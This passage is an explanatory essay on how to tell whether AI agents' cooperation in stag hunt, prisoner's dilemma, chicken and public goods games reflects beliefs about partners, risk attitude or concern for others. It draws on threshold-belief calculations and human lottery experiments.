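# Telling strategic from risk-driven cooperation in AI agents

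## What a cooperative choice leaves open

Game theory studies decisions whose results depend on what other decision-makers do. A game consists of players, the actions each can take, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. Economists have long run small games with people to learn when they cooperate. Researchers now run the same games with language models, the text-generating programs behind systems such as ChatGPT, because people increasingly let these models act for them among other agents. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) gives budget allocation, shared use of computing power and negotiations over common resources as examples.

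Such studies often report a cooperation rate, the share of choices that were cooperative. An agent can have a high rate because it expects its partner to cooperate, tolerates risk, or gives weight to its partner's payoff. It can also have a high rate if it chooses the cooperative action regardless of the payoffs.

The payoff matrix below describes a stag hunt, a game for two players with two actions each. The name comes from a story by Rousseau in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone.

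| | Partner: Stag | Partner: Hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 9, 9 | 1, 8 |
| Hare | 8, 1 | 8, 8 |

The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff, and the second is the partner's. Stag, the cooperative action, yields 9 if the partner also chooses Stag and 1 otherwise. Hare yields 8 in either case. Carlsson and van Damme (1991), in *Equilibrium Selection in Stag Hunt Games*, define the game for any number of players as a choice between a safe action with a certain payoff and a risky action whose payoff rises as more players take it. The two-player game has two stable outcomes, both players on Stag or both on Hare. Each is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player gains by switching alone.

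To have a language-model agent play a game, the researcher gives it a prompt with the rules and payoffs, plus the history if the game has several rounds, and asks for a move. A script then extracts the move from the reply. In the stag hunt, *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) has the agent reason step by step, including a prediction of what the other three players will do, and then give its choice in a fixed format. *Be Careful Who You Trust* (Liu, Dalton and colleagues, 2026) collects an action, a confidence between 0 and 1 and a one-sentence justification. A model's output is partly random, to a degree controlled by a setting called temperature, so the same prompt can lead to Stag on one run and Hare on the next. Researchers therefore repeat each condition and report frequencies; Huynh and colleagues ran ten games of each.

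### The threshold belief

A player who moves without seeing the partner's move faces strategic uncertainty, which Bruttel, Bulutay and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring strategic-uncertainty attitudes*, describe as uncertainty about the purposeful behaviour of other players. It differs from the uncertainty of a die or a roulette wheel, a distinction that Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2004), in *Measuring Strategic Uncertainty in Coordination Games*, trace to the economist Frank Knight. In their account, a lottery has given probabilities, even if nobody knows them, whereas the outcome of a game depends on social interaction. Still, as Bruttel and colleagues observe, any choice in a simultaneous game is a choice between lotteries whose outcomes depend on the other players. In the game above, Hare is a lottery that always yields 8, and Stag is a lottery between 9 and 1 whose odds depend on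 the partner's behaviour.

To value that lottery, an agent needs a belief and a utility function. The belief is the probability p it assigns to its partner hunting stag. The utility function gives each outcome a number for how much the agent values it. In the standard model, the agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the possible utilities weighted by its belief. For a language model, both terms describe its behavior. Liu and colleagues compute a similar probability from the reports an agent has seen, and they warn against treating it as a measurement of an internal belief.

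Risk attitude is how much expected payoff an agent will give up to avoid or obtain uncertainty, and the shape of the agent's utility function represents it. Bruttel and colleagues use a standard family of utility functions, x^(1−r)/(1−r), where x is the payoff and r is the degree of relative risk aversion. At r = 0, the agent is risk-neutral and cares only about the average payoff. When r is positive, each additional point adds less utility than the one before. The formula is undefined at r = 1, so the natural logarithm, ln x, replaces it.

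A risk-neutral agent is indifferent between Stag and Hare when their average payoffs are equal:

9p + 1(1 − p) = 8, so p = 7/8 = 0.875.

For an agent with logarithmic utility the condition is

p ln 9 + (1 − p) ln 1 = ln 8, so p = ln 8 / ln 9 = 0.946,

since ln 1 is zero. The probability at which an agent is indifferent is its threshold belief. Above it the agent hunts stag, below it hare. More risk aversion raises the threshold in this game (at r = 2 it is 0.984), and a taste for risk lowers it (at r = −1 it is 0.788). The direction is not the same in every game.

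### Two explanations for one choice

Suppose an agent chooses Hare. It may be risk-neutral and believe that its partner will hunt stag with probability 0.85, in which case Stag is worth 7.8 on average, less than the sure 8 from Hare. Or it may have logarithmic utility and believe the probability is 0.90. Stag then averages 8.2, but the agent values it only as much as a sure payoff of about 7.2, its certainty equivalent, so it also chooses Hare. The choice is the same in both cases, although the first agent trusts its partner less and the second is more averse to risk.

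Repeating the game does not separate an agent's belief from its attitude to risk. If the agent follows the model without error, a single Hare rules out a risk-neutral agent with a belief above 0.875 and a logarithmic one with a belief above 0.946, and a hundred Hares in a hundred runs rule out nothing more. Varying the payoff of Hare is not enough either. If a researcher lowers it step by step and the agent switches to Stag at 7.2, the agent could be risk-neutral with a belief of 0.775 or logarithmic with a belief of 0.90. The switch gives one equation with two unknowns, belief and attitude to risk. Heinemann and colleagues get the second equation from the same person's choices between lotteries and sure payments.

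Economists call this an identification problem. *Measuring Expectations* (Manski, 2004) explains that observed choices may fit many combinations of preferences and expectations. Manski illustrates this with the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a responder part of a sum of money and both get nothing if the responder refuses. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters had taken this as evidence of a preference for fairness. Manski sets up six types of proposer by combining two utility functions with three beliefs about which offers responders accept. The proposer maximizes either their own payoff or the product of both players' payoffs, which counts each equally. Four of the six types offer exactly half, but two of those four care only about their own money and offer half because they expect responders to refuse anything less. Economists had usually avoided the problem by assuming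 that people's expectations are correct, which Manski considers often extremely implausible. He proposes asking people how likely they think different outcomes are.

The same shortcut appears in work on language models. *LLMs as Policy-Agnostic Teammates* (2025) adds lines such as "You are risk averse" to a stag hunt prompt and scores fifteen decisions with a "Risk Index", the number of Hares minus the number of Stags, divided by the total. Scores above 0.2 count as risk-averse and scores below −0.2 as risk-seeking. The index can show whether the added line changes the choices, but it cannot measure risk attitude, because the risk-neutral agent with a belief of 0.85 in the game above would choose Hare every time and score 1, the most risk-averse value. It is also unclear whether an instruction to be cautious changes the model's utility function or lowers its estimate of how likely its partner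 is to choose Stag.

In Liu and colleagues' study, agents speak in turn, so the first speaker in a round has no reports from that round to go on. Liu and colleagues leave those turns out of the comparison rather than infer the speaker's belief from its action. If the agent follows the threshold rule, choosing Stag implies a belief at or above the threshold, but they are testing that rule and so can't assume it.

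### Concern for the partner, and defaults

The calculation so far assumes that the agent counts only its own payoff. If a risk-neutral agent also counts its partner's payoff, with weight w, the threshold belief falls to 7/(8(1 + w)), because choosing Stag instead of Hare raises the partner's payoff from 1 to 9 if the partner hunts stag and doesn't change it if the partner hunts hare. An agent that weighs both payoffs equally has a threshold of 0.4375, half the selfish one, so it will hunt stag even if it thinks its partner is equally likely to hunt stag or hare. An observer who saw that choice and assumed the agent was selfish and risk-neutral would conclude that its belief was at least 0.875.

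Experimenters have to discover whether a human player cares about others, but a language model's prompt may supply that concern. *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (2026) uses a four-player stag hunt in which the prompt gives the agent the sole objective of maximising its personal score. The prompt of Liu and colleagues sets the goal of helping the group coordinate on the best equilibrium. Huynh and colleagues use a basic prompt that never states the player's goal but does say that the group "must" reach its target. Cooperation rates from these three prompts are hard to compare because a model that follows its instructions is maximising something different in each.

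An agent may also cooperate regardless of the payoffs. A default is a choice that stays nearly the same when the incentives change. Huynh and colleagues introduce the term for a game in which six players pay into a common pool to avert a catastrophe. They say a model has a default if its contributions stay nearly flat as the probability of the catastrophe varies under a fixed prompt. They make no claim about the reasoning behind this behaviour. A default can come from the prompt. Rules that give a group target and a number of rounds suggest an equal split, and a model that only calculates and contributes its equal share will appear cooperative.

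Self-play, in which every player is a copy of the same model, makes default behavior particularly hard to detect. Two copies that hunt stag out of habit earn 9 each, as do two copies that have each worked out that the other will hunt stag, and nothing in the record of the game distinguishes the two pairs.

### Varying one thing at a time

Every choice under strategic uncertainty that fits the model involves both a belief and a risk attitude, so the useful question is which of them changes the choice when it varies and the other stays fixed. Cooperation is strategic if it changes with the agent's expectation of what the partner will do or, in a repeated game, of how the partner will respond, and risk-driven if it changes with the agent's attitude to uncertain payoffs.

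The two hare hunters respond differently to changes in beliefs and payoffs. If both are convinced that the partner hunts stag with probability 0.90, the risk-neutral agent, which had believed 0.85, is now above its threshold of 0.875 and switches to Stag. The logarithmic agent already held that belief and stays with Hare. If we instead keep their original beliefs and add 20 points to every payoff, the logarithmic agent switches and the risk-neutral agent does not. The risk-neutral threshold is still 0.875, but the logarithmic threshold drops from 0.946 to 0.891, because the gap between a good and a bad outcome matters less to an agent that is sure of at least 21 points.

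Doubt about a partner and aversion to risk predict different behaviour once an agent is deployed. Evidence that a new partner is reliable may be enough to get a doubtful agent to cooperate but not a risk-averse one, while a change in the stakes can persuade only the risk-averse one. A cooperation rate from one game with one partner is not enough to predict either response.

Both labels can apply to the same agent. The logarithmic agent with a belief of 0.90 would hunt stag if its belief rose to 0.95 or if it became risk-neutral. With a belief of 0.5, it would need an extreme taste for risk, an r of about −5, to hunt stag, so within any ordinary range of risk attitudes only a change in belief would change its choice. Whether risk attitude can make a difference therefore depends on the agent's belief, and a test that ignores beliefs may miss a real effect of risk attitude.

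### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

The game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten named two ways of ranking the equilibria of such a game, payoff dominance and risk dominance. An equilibrium is payoff-dominant if it gives every player a higher payoff than the other equilibrium. In the 9/1/8 game, that is both players choosing Stag. *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim, 2020) defines the risk-dominant action as the best response to a partner who is equally likely to choose either action. Against such a partner, the average payoff is 5 for Stag and 8 for Hare, so Hare is risk-dominant.

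They also use a finer measure, the basin of attraction of Stag, which is the highest probability that the partner will choose Hare at which Stag is still worth choosing. The basin equals one minus the threshold belief, so it is 0.125 here, and Stag is risk-dominant when the basin exceeds one half. Cooperation in the 9/1/8 game is about as fragile as any they found in eight earlier experiments with people, where the basin ranged from 1/8 to 2/3.

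Risk dominance is a property of the game's payoffs. Hare is risk-dominant in the 9/1/8 game whatever the player's attitude to risk, so an agent that picks it has not shown risk aversion. The human evidence supports distinguishing risk dominance from risk aversion. Dal Bó and colleagues found that people hunted stag more often as stag's basin of attraction grew, although risk dominance alone was neither necessary nor sufficient for a majority to hunt stag. In some sessions they used a lottery procedure designed to make players behave as if risk-neutral, and this did not change how often people hunted stag.

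The one connection between the two is that risk aversion can change which action is risk-dominant. Nax and Newton (2019) treat risk aversion as a concave transformation of a game's payoffs, meaning one with diminishing returns. If Hare is worth 4 points instead of 8, Stag is risk-dominant in points, with a threshold of 0.375. For an agent with logarithmic utility, the threshold is 0.631, so Hare is the better choice when the other player is equally likely to choose either action.

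## Games in which risk attitude can change the choice

An agent's attitude to risk can change its choice only in a game where neither action is always better. Let A be the utility an agent gains by cooperating instead of defecting when its partner cooperates, and let B be the same gain when its partner defects. Either can be negative. An agent that believes its partner will cooperate with probability p does better to cooperate when pA + (1 − p)B is positive. If A and B are both negative, that sum is negative at every p, so the agent defects whatever it believes. If they have opposite signs, there is a threshold belief, equal to |B|/(|A| + |B|), and the shape of the agent's utility function can change it. For a risk-neutral agent in the 9/1/8 stag hunt, A is 1 and B is −7, so the threshold is 7/8, as before.

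### The one-shot prisoner's dilemma and the linear public goods game

In the prisoner's dilemma, both numbers are negative. In a common version, two players who cooperate get 3 points each, and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting gets a player 5 points instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Any agent that prefers more points to fewer has u(5) > u(3) and u(1) > u(0), however curved its utility function is, so it defects whatever its risk attitude and whatever it believes the other player will do. In game theory terms, defection dominates cooperation.

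Defection guarantees at least 1 point, while cooperation guarantees nothing. Defection also has the higher maximum and the wider spread of payoffs, so a risk-seeking agent has as much reason to defect as a risk-averse one.

The result also holds when players follow prospect theory instead of expected utility. In this model of human choice from behavioural economics, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, feel losses more strongly than gains, and give small probabilities too much weight. Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi (2026), in *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics*, cite a proof by Leclerc that mutual defection remains the equilibrium for players with such preferences. They also simulated both kinds of player, using simple reward-learning programs, not language models. Most pairings ended in mutual defection, with two exceptions. In one, a learner cooperated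 about 10% of the time when its reference point followed its opponent's earnings. Waldner and colleagues could not explain why. Their programs choose at random between actions of nearly equal value, so some of this cooperation may not reflect a preference.

The linear public goods game extends the same incentive to a group. Each player decides how much of an endowment to put into a common pot, and the experimenter multiplies the pot and divides it equally among all players. With four players and a multiplier of 1.6, a player who contributes one point gets 0.4 back and loses 0.6, regardless of what the others contribute. Because this loss is certain, contributing involves no risk that a player could seek or avoid. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), which gives language models a score for how similar the other player is to them, found cooperation harder to get in this game than in any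 other it tested. The argument about risk holds only if the return on each point is constant, so it does not cover the game in which players pay to avert a catastrophe, where contributions matter only if the group reaches its target.

Cooperation in either game needs another explanation, and one obvious possibility is that the agent cares about its partner's payoff. Suppose it gives that payoff half the weight of its own. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating is then worth 4.5 against a cooperator and 2.5 against a defector, while defecting is worth 5 and 1.5, so defection no longer dominates. A risk-neutral agent with these values cooperates if it thinks the probability that its partner will cooperate is below 2/3, and an agent with logarithmic utility over the same values cooperates if it thinks that probability is below 0.83. Risk attitude can change the choice here, but only because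 the agent also values its partner's points. If an experimenter found that risk attitude predicted cooperation in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the first things to check would be whether the players cared about each other's payoffs and whether they had understood the game.

The dominance argument also holds the partner's choice fixed while the agent compares its actions. An agent that believes its partner is a copy, certain to reach the same decision, compares 3 for mutual cooperation with 1 for mutual defection and cooperates. This belief is plausible in self-play, and it also leads to the same choice at any risk attitude.

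*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests AI safety risks with game scenarios, reports that both models cooperated in 47% of its prisoner's dilemma cases. If the models treated the payoffs as their own and the game as played only once, risk aversion cannot explain either the cooperation or the defection.

### Repeated play as a stag hunt between plans

Repetition changes the incentives because a player can reward or punish what its partner did earlier. Suppose the same two players meet again with probability 0.75 after every round, so the expected length of the game is 1/(1 − 0.75) = 4 rounds. Consider two plans. A constant defector always defects. A conditional cooperator starts by cooperating and stops if its partner defects, as in the strategies known as grim trigger, which never forgives a defection, and tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move. The expected totals for the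 row player are:

| | Partner: conditional cooperation | Partner: constant defection |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperation | 12 | 3 |
| Constant defection | 8 | 4 |

The game lasts an expected four rounds. Two conditional cooperators each earn 3 per round, and two defectors each earn 1. When a conditional cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator earns 0 and the defector earns 5 in the first round, and both earn 1 in each round after that.

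These totals form a stag hunt in which the players choose plans instead of single moves. Conditional cooperation gains 4 points if the partner has chosen it too and loses 1 point if the partner always defects, so the risk-neutral threshold belief is 1/5, or 0.2. For an agent with logarithmic utility the threshold is

ln(4/3) / (ln(4/3) + ln(12/8)) = 0.415,

or about 0.42. An agent that gives its partner a 30% chance of being a conditional cooperator would cooperate if it were risk-neutral and defect if it had logarithmic utility.

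The logarithmic figure treats the four totals as sure amounts, but the length of the game is random even when the partner's plan is known, so the figure understates the effect of risk aversion. One game in four ends after the first round, and a conditional cooperator who met a defector then has a total of zero, whose logarithm is minus infinity. Taken literally, this means an agent with logarithmic utility over its total would cooperate only if it were certain that its partner was not a defector. Square-root utility (r = 0.5) is finite at zero, and its threshold rises from 0.30 with sure totals to 0.52 once the random length is included. The agent therefore faces two risks, one from its partner and one from the random length of the game. Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, give each its own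 term in their model of learning agents, because partners change their strategies over time while the environment's randomness stays the same.

The game must also be likely enough to continue. With these payoffs, conditional cooperation beats defection against another conditional cooperator only if the continuation probability is above one half. At 0.25, the expected length is 1.33 rounds, and defecting against a conditional cooperator earns an expected 5.33 points, compared with 4 for cooperating. A risk-neutral or risk-averse agent then defects whatever it believes about the other player, as in the one-shot game.

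A language model can misjudge how long a game will last. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) quotes Google's Gemini explaining a move in a game with a 75% chance of ending after each round. Gemini gave the expected duration as 4 rounds, which would be correct for a 75% chance of continuing, and argued for cooperating because earning 3 points a round would add up to more than a single payoff of 5. If the explanation reflects how Gemini chose, it cooperated because of an arithmetical mistake, not because of its attitude to risk or an unusual trust in its partner.

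Researchers sometimes don't tell players how long a repeated game will last. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), language models played such a game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and could exchange messages. They cooperated in 89 to 95% of valid responses through round 15. If both players had known which round was the last, standard theory would predict defection throughout, because nobody has a reason to cooperate in the final round, so nobody has one in the round before it, and so on back to the start. Without a known end, conditional cooperation can be an equilibrium if the players think the game is likely enough to continue, and the paper interprets its result this way. But no one can calculate the threshold belief for these models, because it depends on how long each model expected to play. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) removes that unknown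 by stating the continuation probability in the prompt, as experimenters do with people.

### Whether the threshold predicts what people do

Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, had 266 students play between 23 and 77 repeated prisoner's dilemmas each, with a new randomly drawn partner every time. They varied the continuation probability (0.5 or 0.75) and the payoff for mutual cooperation, and calculated the threshold for each version on the assumption of risk neutrality. Cooperation in the first round fell as the threshold rose, with one small reversal:

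| Threshold belief | First-round cooperation |
|---|---|
| 0.16 | 85% |
| 0.27 | 61% |
| 0.38 | 39% |
| 0.72 | 19% |
| 0.81 | 26% |
| None (defection always better) | 10% |

The relation took time to emerge. In the students' first repeated game, cooperation ranged only from 34% to 57%, and it was lower in the version with a threshold of 0.27 than in the one with 0.72.

Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, later pooled and reanalysed data on such experiments from 15 papers, with 2,415 participants and some 157,000 choices. By the seventh repeated game, 56% of participants cooperated in the first round when the threshold was below one half, and 16% when it was one half or higher. After participants had played more games, the exact value of the threshold made a difference only below one half. The threshold is far from a complete explanation,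 since most people still defected in some versions of the game where it was low. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) found that it also accounts for an important part of the differences in initial cooperation in games of fixed length, where players know which round is the last.

The two-by-two table describes the decision that most people faced, even though a repeated game allows infinitely many plans. Constant defection, grim trigger and tit-for-tat together made up the majority of the strategies in 15 of the 17 versions for which the survey has estimates. Grim trigger and tit-for-tat earn the same against each other and against a constant defector, so the table can treat them as one plan.

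These studies don't show that risk aversion drives repeated cooperation, because their threshold depends only on the payoffs and the continuation probability. People's own attitudes to risk predicted cooperation much less well. Of the four studies that Dal Bó and Fréchette reviewed on this point, only one, by Sabater-Grande and Georgantzis, found that risk-averse people cooperated less. Its participants played a single repeated game, and the experimenters had grouped them by risk aversion without telling them. Grouping could have magnified a small initial difference, because cautious players who defected early were facing other cautious players. In a separate experiment, Sherstyuk and colleagues paid some participants for every round and others for only the last round. The two schemes create the same incentives only for risk-neutral players, but people behaved similarly under both.

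The weak correlation is compatible with the model. In the simplified calculation for the 5/3/1/0 game, changing from risk neutrality to logarithmic utility alters a person's choice only if their belief lies between 0.2 and 0.42. If most people are more hopeful or more pessimistic than that, their risk attitudes will have little effect on their choices. The evidence that beliefs matter is stronger. In the pooled data, people whose previous partner had opened with cooperation were 12 percentage points more likely to open with cooperation in the next game, most probably against someone else.

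### Chicken

In chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve (cooperate) or go straight (defect). In one version, a player who cooperates earns 5 if the partner also cooperates and 3 if the partner defects, while a player who defects earns 10 if the partner cooperates and 2 if the partner also defects. Each player therefore earns more by doing the opposite of what the partner does. Cooperation is the safe action because its payoffs of 3 and 5 lie between defection's payoffs of 2 and 10.

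A risk-neutral agent cooperates if

5p + 3(1 − p) > 10p + 2(1 − p), so p < 1/6.

It cooperates, in other words, only if it is fairly sure that its partner will not. With logarithmic utility the condition is

p ln 5 + (1 − p) ln 3 > p ln 10 + (1 − p) ln 2, so p < 0.37.

At r = 2 the limit is 0.625. An agent that puts the chance of its partner cooperating at 25% will defect if it is risk-neutral and cooperate if it has logarithmic utility. Risk aversion therefore raises cooperation in chicken, but lowers it in the stag hunt.

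Risk aversion raises the threshold in both games. It makes differences between high payoffs matter less relative to differences between low ones, and in both games the payoffs at stake are higher when the partner cooperates. The higher threshold discourages cooperation in the stag hunt, where the agent cooperates when its belief is above the threshold, but encourages it in chicken, where the agent cooperates when its belief is below.

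The threshold also depends on the penalty for a crash, so frequent swerving does not by itself show caution. In Waldner and colleagues' version, each driver loses 10 points in a crash, a driver who swerves alone loses 1, and one who goes straight alone earns 1. Even a risk-neutral driver then swerves unless it thinks its partner is more than 90% likely to swerve. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, most models swerved about 90% of the time when they had no information about the other player. The paper identifies this rate as the game's mixed equilibrium, in which both players randomise and neither gains by changing its odds. In theory, two risk-neutral players with correct beliefs would swerve at this rate.

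The same caution applies to *GT-HarmBench*, where both models cooperated in 77% of chicken cases and 47% of prisoner's dilemma cases. *GT-HarmBench* suggests that the catastrophic payoffs of mutual defection deter models that would otherwise defect. Those payoffs would also deter a risk-neutral agent that thought its partner might defect.

### Direction by game

The comparison below assumes that an agent counts only its own payoff. One threshold is for a risk-neutral agent and the other is for an agent with logarithmic utility. Both treat the repeated game's totals as certain.

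| Game | Safe action | When the agent cooperates | Effect of risk aversion on cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot prisoner's dilemma | Neither; defection dominates | Never | None |
| Linear public goods game | Neither; contributing nothing dominates | Never | None |
| Stag hunt (9/1/8) | Hare, the non-cooperative action | Belief above 0.875 or 0.946 | Lowers it |
| Repeated prisoner's dilemma (5/3/1/0, continuation 0.75) | Constant defection | Belief above 0.2 or 0.42 | Lowers it |
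| Chicken (5 or 3 against 10 or 2) | Swerving, the cooperative action | Belief below 0.17 or 0.37 | Raises it |

An average cooperation rate across such games can hide a large effect of risk attitude. Suppose two agents both expect a partner to cooperate with probability 0.9 in the stag hunt and 0.25 in chicken. The risk-neutral agent hunts stag (cooperates) and goes straight (defects), while the agent with logarithmic utility hunts hare (defects) and swerves (cooperates). They choose differently in both games, but each has a cooperation rate of 50%. Adding the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where both defect, lowers both rates to one third.

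A model's average cooperation rate across different games can conceal how often it takes the safe action. *Same Game, Different Story* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed cooperation rates from the charts of an earlier study by Lorè and Heydari. When the prompt described a business meeting, GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, cooperated in 0% of prisoner's dilemmas, 0% of chicken games and 82% of stag hunts, an average of 27%. A model that cooperated in 82% of chicken games and never in the other two would have the same average but would have taken the safe action far more often.

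A researcher can avoid the cancellation by reporting each game separately, or by counting safe choices instead of cooperative ones. Neither method separates risk attitude from beliefs about the partner. GPT-4's choices in the stag hunt and chicken, for example, could reflect either a taste for risk or an expectation that its partner would cooperate.

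## Replacing the partner with a lottery that pays the same

An experimenter can remove the partner from a game and keep the payoffs. In the 9/1/8 stag hunt, a payoff-equivalent lottery yields 9 or 1, just as Stag does, but a chance device determines the outcome. The experimenter tells the agent the odds. An agent that cares only about its own payoffs and their probabilities will value the game and the lottery equally if it thinks the odds are the same. An agent that values them differently is reacting to something about the other player.

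The comparison has four steps:

1. Find the certainty equivalent of choosing Stag in the game, which is the smallest sure payment the agent would accept instead.
2. Ask the agent how likely its partner is to hunt stag, or estimate this from how partners have behaved.
3. Find the certainty equivalent of a lottery that pays 9 with that probability and 1 otherwise.
4. Subtract the lottery's certainty equivalent from the game's.

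The agent with logarithmic utility and a belief of 0.90 values Stag at about 7.2, the same as a lottery with a 90% chance of 9. The difference is zero because the agent's risk aversion lowers both values by the same amount. If the agent would instead accept 6.5 to give up playing Stag, the difference of −0.7 would measure how much it dislikes depending on a partner.

People may misstate the lowest payment they would accept instead of playing, for instance to bargain for more. Economists discourage this with a procedure by Becker, DeGroot and Marschak. The participant states a minimum, and a computer then draws a random sum. The participant receives the sum if it is at least the minimum, and plays otherwise. Someone who overstates their minimum may miss a payment they would have preferred, and someone who understates it may have to take a payment they value less than playing. A price list,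 which asks the participant to choose between the lottery and each of a series of rising sure payments, serves the same purpose.

The sure payment has to come from outside the game. If the experimenter raises the payoff of Hare instead, the partner's incentives change too, and the agent has reason to revise its belief about the partner.

### Matching the odds

A lottery with the wrong odds creates a difference where none exists. Suppose a risk-neutral agent thinks its partner will hunt stag with probability 0.75 and has no feelings either way about depending on others. Stag is then worth 7 to it. The result of the comparison depends on which lottery the experimenter picks:

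| Lottery's chance of paying 9 | Value of the lottery | Value of Stag in the game | Apparent effect of the partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 7 | +2 |
| 0.75 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| 0.875 | 8 | 7 | −1 |

The agent seems to enjoy depending on a partner when the comparison is the 50% lottery, but seems to dislike it when the comparison is the 87.5% lottery. For a risk-neutral agent in this game, every ten percentage points of mismatch adds a false difference of 0.8 points.

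Setting the lottery's odds to the rate at which partners actually hunt stag works only if the agent knows that rate. If 90% of partners hunt stag but the agent expects 75%, the lottery is worth 8.2 points while the agent values hunting stag with a partner at 7, so it appears averse to partners by 1.2 points. Setting the odds to the agent's stated belief avoids this error but requires the agent to report its belief accurately. The experimenter can also tell the agent how often earlier partners hunted stag and use that rate in both tasks, provided the agent believes it applies to its own partner.

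### Lotteries with unknown odds

A game differs from an ordinary lottery both because another player decides the outcome and because the agent hasn't been told the odds. Many people dislike unknown odds even when no other player is involved. They would rather bet on an urn with 50 winning and 50 losing balls than on one with an unknown mix, a preference economists call ambiguity aversion.

A third condition separates the effect of not knowing the odds from the effect of facing a player. The payoffs stay the same and a chance device still decides the outcome, but the experimenter does not disclose the odds. If an agent values the game at 6.5 and the known lottery at 7.2, then valuing the unknown lottery at 6.5 would mean it discounts the game because it doesn't know the odds, while valuing it at 7.2 would mean it does so because it faces a player. The agent's beliefs also matter here, because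 it may guess different odds for the unknown lottery than for its partner.

### Experiments with people

Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2009) had people play coordination games and a lottery that looked nearly identical on screen. Their 2004 working paper reports 174 participants in Frankfurt and Barcelona, in groups of 4, 7 or 10. Each made forty choices between a safe payment of €1.50 to €15 and an uncertain option worth €15 or nothing. In ten choices, the uncertain option was a lottery with a 2/3 chance of winning. In the other thirty, it paid out only if at least a third, at least two thirds, or all of the other group members also chose it.

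Most people took the uncertain option when the safe payment was low and switched once as it rose. In Frankfurt, 131 people followed this pattern throughout. The switching point, which Heinemann and colleagues treat as a certainty equivalent, compared with the lottery's as follows:

| Share of the others who had to join | Game above lottery | Equal | Game below lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 72 people | 39 | 20 |
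| Two thirds | 23 | 40 | 68 |
| All | 15 | 16 | 100 |

The lottery's odds did not match the games', so the results don't show that people like strategic uncertainty in easy games and dislike it in hard ones. When two thirds of the others had to join, the chance that a random group of seven from the Frankfurt sample would succeed was 90% at a safe payment of €1.50 and 4% at €9, and no single lottery can match both. The chance also depended on the participants. At €7.50 it was 13% in Frankfurt and 83% in Barcelona, so a lottery with a 2/3 chance of winning offered much better odds than the game in Frankfurt and worse odds than the game in Barcelona.

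Bruttel and colleagues add that the safe payment in this experiment was part of the game. Each step up the list made the safe option better for everyone, so people faced a slightly different game at each step and had reason to expect different behaviour from the others.

Heinemann and colleagues instead estimated each person's utility function from the lottery choices and then worked out what belief would explain that person's choices in the games. Most people underestimated the chance of success when a third of the others had to join and overestimated it when two thirds or all had to. The calculation assumes that people value a game exactly as they would a lottery with the odds they expect. An experimenter can use one comparison to work out either the belief or the effect of facing a player, but only if they already know the other.

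The experiment offers some evidence that risk attitude affects coordination. People who took the lottery more often also took the uncertain option more often in the games. In Frankfurt, each additional lottery choice was associated with about 0.55 more uncertain choices in a game, controlling for the share who had to join, group size, age, gender and personality scores. Some of this association may arise because the two tasks had nearly identical screens, so a person who simply favoured the uncertain option would have chosen it in both.

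In *"Betting on nature" or "betting on others"*, Chierchia, Nagel and Coricelli (2018) added the lottery with unknown odds. In each of four conditions, 75 students in Trento chose between a safe payment of €1 to €15 and an uncertain option worth €15 or nothing. In a stag hunt, the uncertain option paid only if the partner chose it too. In an entry game, a relative of chicken, it paid only if the partner did not choose it. The lottery with known odds was a draw from an urn with one red and one blue ball. For the lottery with unknown odds, the experimenters put two red and two blue balls in a second urn and removed two without showing them. Each student made 19 choices per condition and learned no results until the end.

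Certainty equivalents were highest in the stag hunt, lower in the known lottery, and lowest in the unknown lottery and the entry game, which did not differ significantly from each other. The gap between the two lotteries is good evidence of ambiguity aversion, because the winning colour was random and so the overall chance of winning was one half in both.

The stag hunt result is harder to interpret because Chierchia and colleagues fixed the known lottery at 50% instead of matching it to what the students expected of their partners. Students who thought a partner was more likely than not to join them would value the stag hunt above the lottery even if they had no liking for strategic uncertainty. Chierchia and colleagues suggest that people may project their own preference for the better outcome onto others, which would raise that expectation. They also point out that concern for the partner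 would produce the same pattern. In the stag hunt, choosing the uncertain option lets the partner win €15 too, while in the entry game it can only keep the partner from winning the prize.

A single certainty equivalent describes choices in the entry game poorly, because students switched between the two options four times on average as the safe payment rose, compared with 2.7 times in the stag hunt. Chierchia and colleagues explain this with models in which people reason about each other's reasoning to different depths. A risk-neutral player who expects partners to choose at random takes the uncertain option up to €7.50 and the safe one above that. A player who expects mostly such partners avoids the uncertain option between about €3 and €7.50, where too many others will take it, and returns to it between €7.50 and €12, where few will. Someone who switches back and forth in this way may therefore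 be reasoning carefully about the partner rather than choosing at random.

Bruttel and colleagues fixed both problems, the unmatched odds and the safe payment inside the game. They ran their experiment in Berlin in 2021 with 228 participants, nearly all students. In both of their games, one action paid €20 or €15 and the other paid €25 or €5. Players got the higher of their chosen action's two payoffs if their partner chose the same action in the stag hunt, or the opposite action in the entry game.

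Participants chose an action and then estimated how many of ten other people in the room would choose a given action. They also stated the smallest sure payment they would accept instead of playing. This payment did not affect the partner's incentives. Earlier in the session, they had valued lotteries with the same payoffs at odds from 0% to 100%, in steps of ten percentage points. So if someone expected seven of the ten to choose the favourable action, they had already valued the matching lottery, with 70% odds. Participants also valued lotteries whose odds the experimenters had drawn from Berlin weather data and kept secret.

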